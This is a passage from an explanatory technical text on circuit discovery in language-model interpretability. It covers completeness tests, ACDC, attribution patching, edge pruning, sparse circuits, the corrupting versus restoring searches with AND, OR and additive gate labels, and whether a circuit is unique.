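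A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backups or negative name movers, differed from the full model by only 0.1, so it was at least as faithful as the 26-head circuit. Completeness tests distinguished the two circuits. When random heads, or all the heads with a given role, were removed from both the full model and the small circuit, the full model did much better.

### A greedy search for missing parts

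A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test for completeness one by one. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole roles, and their circuit did well on both. They also searched greedily for a subset that would expose a large difference:

1. Start with an empty set K.
2. Draw ten heads at random from the rest of the circuit.
3. Add to K the head that increases the incompleteness score most.
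4. Repeat, keeping a record of every set along the way.

The search was run ten times, and the five worst sets were kept. The incompleteness score reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score gap, so the circuit failed its hardest test. The smaller circuit of 13 heads did about as badly.

The search found sets that mix heads with several roles. One contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, which gives little idea of what the circuit lacks. The text describes step 3 as above, but the printed pseudocode picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, without comparing it with the full model. Either version can prove a circuit incomplete by finding one subset that exposes a difference between the circuit and the model, but neither can prove it complete, because a greedy search may miss such subsets.

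### ACDC: removing edges from output to input

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for circuits. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), is a form of backward elimination on edges. It measures damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The steps are:

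1. Start with the whole network and visit its components in order, from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge into the current component, replace the value it carries with its value on a contrasting prompt.
3. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge replaced. Otherwise restore it.
4. When every edge has had its turn, return the edges that still carry their original values.

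GPT-2 small has about 33,000 edges at the level of detail used in most of the experiments. In one test, the model had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all in a circuit that other researchers had found by hand. On the names task, with τ = 0.0575, it kept edges between nine heads, all of which were among the 26. That run used a coarser graph and took 8 minutes on one A100 GPU. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

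The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. A thousand removals that each add 0.001 add 1 altogether, so researchers still have to compare the final circuit with the full model.

ACDC also tests each edge only once, and an edge needed early in the search may become unnecessary after later removals. Hadad and colleagues show that repeating the pass until no single edge can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of edges. For 33,000 edges, this could take hundreds of millions of tests. A binary search needs only about 15, but it guarantees only that at least one edge in the resulting circuit is indispensable.

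### Small circuits that match the hand-made answer

A task with a smaller model shows the trade-off between a circuit's size and its faithfulness. Conmy and colleagues studied a four-layer model that predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function. Stefan Heimersheim, who also co-wrote the ACDC paper, and Jett Janiak had already proposed a circuit for this task.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Average score gap |
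|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Proposed by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The ACDC circuit with 34 edges closely resembles the hand-made one. But both have a negative score gap, so on average they favour a wrong name. Resembling a hand-made circuit therefore doesn't show that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

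ACDC tends to miss components that make the right answer less likely. Removing a negative name mover widens the score gap, so when ACDC is set to preserve that gap, it discards the head as unnecessary. On the names task, ACDC found no negative name movers with this measure at any threshold, and with KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds. At τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 edges, including some from negative name movers and some from heads outside the hand-traced circuit.

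Maximising the score gap can also produce circuits that exaggerate the behaviour. Some small circuits for the names task had a gap above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

### Attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

*Attribution patching* replaces ACDC's thousands of trial removals with an estimate from gradients. Let x be the value that an edge carries on the original prompt, x̃ its value on the contrasting prompt, and L the measure of the model's output. The estimated effect of replacing x with x̃ is

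(x̃ − x) · ∂L/∂x.

The model runs once on each prompt, and one backward pass on the original prompt gives the gradients for every edge. The method then ranks the edges by estimated effect and keeps the top ones, without updating the ranking as it removes edges. It approximates single ablation, because each gradient measures the effect of a small change to one edge while all the others keep their original values.

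Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two other methods. One ranks components by the size of their attribution patching estimates, and the other learns a mask over components. The researchers scored each method on how well it separated the edges of the hand-traced names circuit from the model's other edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| What the search preserves | Replacement | ACDC | Gradient estimate | Learned mask |
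|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Contrasting prompt | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| KL divergence | Zero | 0.539 | 0.792 | 0.486 |
| Score gap | Contrasting prompt | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |
| Score gap | Zero | 0.447 | 0.836 | 0.393 |

ACDC did best with KL divergence and contrasting prompts, the settings that Conmy and colleagues recommend. The gradient estimate did best in the other three comparisons, and its results hardly changed with the settings. The reference circuit had 1,041 edges, and Conmy and colleagues warn that it probably includes unnecessary edges and omits some important ones.

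Newer evidence also favours gradients. In the 2025 MIB benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues found that gradient estimates and learned masks located circuits best. The gradient method whose scores were given earlier found circuits that scored far better than random ones.

### Edge pruning: learning which edges to keep

*Edge pruning* applies the learned masks described earlier to edges, using replacement values from a contrasting prompt. Training reduces the KL divergence from the full model while pushing the number of edges towards a target. The mask values come from the *hard concrete* distribution, which often produces exact zeros and ones but still lets gradients through.

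Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced edge pruning in 2024. On GPT-2 small, they reported circuits with fewer than half as many edges as earlier methods needed for the same faithfulness. They also applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than a hundred times larger, and found circuits that matched the full model's performance on their tasks with more than 99.96 per cent of the edges removed. Edge pruning requires a training run for each task, whereas attribution patching requires a few passes per prompt.

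### Sparse features and sparse weights

A circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks can be small but still hard to interpret, because each component may do several unrelated things. Researchers have tried two ways to get simpler components.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues built circuits from sparse autoencoder features. They estimated each feature's effect from gradients and kept the features whose effect exceeded a threshold. A circuit could also include, as a separate element, the part of each activation vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 100 elements accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The count excludes the computation needed to train the autoencoders, and the connections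 between even a few features can involve complicated computation.

The other approach trains the language model itself to be sparse. In 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with nearly all their weights set to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). For simple tasks in Python code, they then learned a mask to find the smallest set of elements that still did the task to a required standard. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

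One of the tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the sparse model, two neurons in the first layer detect a quotation mark and its kind. An attention head in a later layer finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. People can follow every step of this circuit, but the model was built to make that possible, so the circuit does not show that an ordinary transformer closes strings in the same way.

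### Corrupting a clean run, restoring a corrupted one

ACDC, attribution patching and edge pruning normally use *noising*, which starts from a run on the original prompt and replaces parts of that run with values from a contrasting one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied what noising misses by comparing it with *denoising*, which starts from a run on the contrasting prompt and restores original values.

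Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy transformer in which two heads feed one component. The component's activation function determines whether it acts as an AND gate, an OR gate or an adder. Corrupting one head measures its loss and restoring one measures its gain, as defined earlier for pairs of elements. An AND gate's output therefore changes only when a head is corrupted, an OR gate's only when one is restored, and an adder's in both cases.

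Chen and colleagues ran all three search methods on the toy model in both directions. Each method found both edges of the additive gate every time. The results for the other gates were:

| Method | AND, corrupting | OR, corrupting | AND, restoring | OR, restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Both edges | One | One | Both edges |
| Attribution patching | Both edges | None | None | Both edges |
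| Edge pruning | Both edges | One | One | Both edges |

ACDC finds only one arm of the OR because it leaves the first arm corrupted when it tests the second. Which arm it keeps depends on the search order, while in edge pruning this depends on the starting mask values. Attribution patching finds neither arm, because a small change in one head does not affect the output while the other head is intact.

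The two directions correspond to the two kinds of set defined at the start. A corrupting search keeps a sufficient set, meaning edges whose original values are enough to preserve the answer. A restoring search keeps a necessary set, meaning edges whose corruption is enough to prevent the answer even when everything else has its original value. A minimal necessary set contains only one input edge for an AND gate, because corrupting either input prevents the answer, but both input edges for an OR gate.

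Chen and colleagues also measure completeness by necessity, removing the whole circuit from the model and checking how much the output changes. This takes a single test, whereas Wang and colleagues' definition involves every subset of the circuit. The necessity test is also easier to pass, since the circuit needs only one edge from each AND gate.

### Separating the three gates

Chen and colleagues combine the two searches to recover every edge of every gate. In ACDC, they add the rise in KL divergence from corrupting an edge to the rise from restoring it, and remove the edge only if the total is below the threshold. This keeps OR edges, which have an effect when restored, and AND edges, which have an effect when corrupted. For attribution patching, they add the two gradient estimates. For edge pruning, they train two masks separately and average them, because the two objectives can interfere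 in a single training run.

They also compare the circuits from the separate searches to label each edge:

- AND: the edge appears only in the circuit from corrupting.
- OR: the edge appears only in the circuit from restoring.
- Additive: the edge appears in both circuits.

This rule conflicts with the results from the toy model. When ACDC corrupts an OR gate, it keeps one of the two edges. Restoring keeps both edges, so one edge appears in both circuits and the rule labels it additive. The same happens to one edge of every AND gate. With ideal gates, the rule works for attribution patching, but for ACDC and edge pruning it mislabels one edge of each two-input AND or OR gate. The combined search would avoid this problem if it recorded the corrupting and restoring effects of each edge separately.

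The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. Chen and colleagues compared a corrupting circuit of 100 edges for the names task with restoring circuits of 60 to 140 edges. The rule labelled many additive edges as AND when the restoring circuit was much smaller, and many as OR when it was much larger. Chen and colleagues therefore used circuits of about equal size.

To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same component of GPT-2 small, 30 times for each component. For edges labelled AND, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR edge did little damage, and removing two additive edges did much more than removing one. The labels therefore capture a real difference on average, even if some are wrong.

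### What the gates look like in GPT-2

In the names circuit, AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles. Name movers, for example, depended on both S-inhibition and induction heads. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. This fits the idea that these heads are interchangeable. The results from Aghilar and colleagues, described earlier, fit less well, because in their original set of ten heads they found more synergy than redundancy among heads with the same role.

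Additive gates contributed most to the output in all the tasks, and AND and OR gates contributed similar, smaller amounts. The proportions of the three kinds of edge depended on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of each, edge pruning found mostly additive edges, and attribution patching found few OR edges. Methods that rank or train edges by their individual effects tend to drop edges that share their effect with others, so these proportions reflect the methods as much as the model. They also depend on circuit size, because the labelling rule always finds equal numbers of AND and OR edges if the corrupting and restoring circuits have exactly the same number of edges.

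Chen and colleagues tested the combined search on the names task, the years task and a grammar task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing one of the same size found by corrupting alone, so the combined circuits were more complete by their measure. The difference was largest for attribution patching. Faithfulness hardly changed for ACDC and edge pruning but improved clearly for attribution patching, which otherwise misses OR gates entirely. Restoring alone gave the least faithful circuits.

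Chen and colleagues acknowledge that similar faithfulness makes it hard to show a practical advantage. They suggest a possible use in combining tasks. When one task needs an edge that another needs removed, the conflict disappears if the edge is one input to an OR gate in the first task.

### Can three gates describe every circuit?

Chen and colleagues state without proof that any circuit can be represented as a combination of AND, OR and additive gates. Exclusive-or is a counterexample under their definitions of the gates. Switching on an input to any of these gates never lowers the output, so the same is true of any combination of them. But when one input to an exclusive-or is already on, switching on the other turns the output off.

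Adding subtraction solves this, because A XOR B equals (A OR B) minus (A AND B). Subtraction does occur in language models, and the negative name movers are an example. But the tests would still mislabel an exclusive-or gate. Suppose both inputs are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, so the output is 0 on both. Changing either input turns the output to 1, whichever prompt the run starts from. Corrupting or restoring either edge therefore has an effect, so the rule labels both edges additive. If coin tosses replace the removed inputs, as in the earlier table, corrupting one input has an effect but restoring one has none, so the rule labels the same gate AND.

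The tests also miss some gates without subtraction. One example is a component that responds when at least two of its three inputs are on. Corrupting one input when all three are on doesn't change the response, and neither does restoring one when all three are corrupted. Attribution patching can therefore miss all three edges in both directions. ACDC removes the first edge it tests and keeps the other two, which the rule then labels additive. The component can be written as a combination of AND and OR gates, (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C), but each input belongs to two of the AND gates and no single label describes it.

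The three labels are more useful as a summary of how an edge responds to two tests, corruption and restoration, than as a list of a circuit's parts. An edge that responds only to corruption probably needs other edges, while other edges can probably substitute for one that responds only to restoration. An edge that responds to both may be additive or part of something more complicated, and the simplest way to find out is to change two edges at once.

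### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions such as exclusive-or, keeping the networks small enough to list every possible circuit. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations that fitted equally well. When they started instead from candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched, more than one algorithm fitted, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

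A network can have several minimal circuits, as the six-component network from Hadad and colleagues shows. Component c₁ computes the output by itself, and either copy of x₁ combined with either copy of x₁ XOR x₂ also computes it. These five circuits are all subset-minimal, and each matches the network exactly on every input. Requiring the smallest circuit would leave only {c₁}, but if the network had a second copy of c₁, there would be two smallest circuits.

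Listing every minimal circuit in a language model is impossible, but repeated searches also find different circuits. Chen and colleagues ran each method 30 times with different random seeds and counted the edges that differed between pairs of circuits, then did the same with the combined search. The table shows how many fewer edges differed, on average, with the combined search for circuits of 1,000 edges.

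| Method | Names task | Years task | Grammar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 21.8 | 23.6 | 19.7 |
| Attribution patching | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Edge pruning | 89.6 | 97.5 | 108.2 |

These results suggest that some of the variation comes from arbitrary choices between the arms of OR gates. Including every arm in the circuit removes those choices. The figures are differences, so they do not show how much variation remained.

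When a task has several valid circuits, comparing a search's result with a hand-traced circuit is also less informative. The search may score badly because it found an equally good alternative. In the names task, for example, the circuits of 13 and 26 heads are both faithful.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether a circuit needs to be unique. Any circuit that can be used to predict or control a model may be good enough for that purpose. But faithfulness and small size are not enough to identify the one mechanism that the model uses, so a circuit should also have to pass other kinds of test.

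A natural compromise is to report the elements that every sufficient circuit shares. If adding elements never breaks a sufficient circuit, these are exactly the elements whose individual removal makes the model fail, so single ablation finds them. This method can fail when components can cancel each other. In the six-component network, removing c₁ from the full model destroys the output, but four of the five minimal circuits do not contain c₁.
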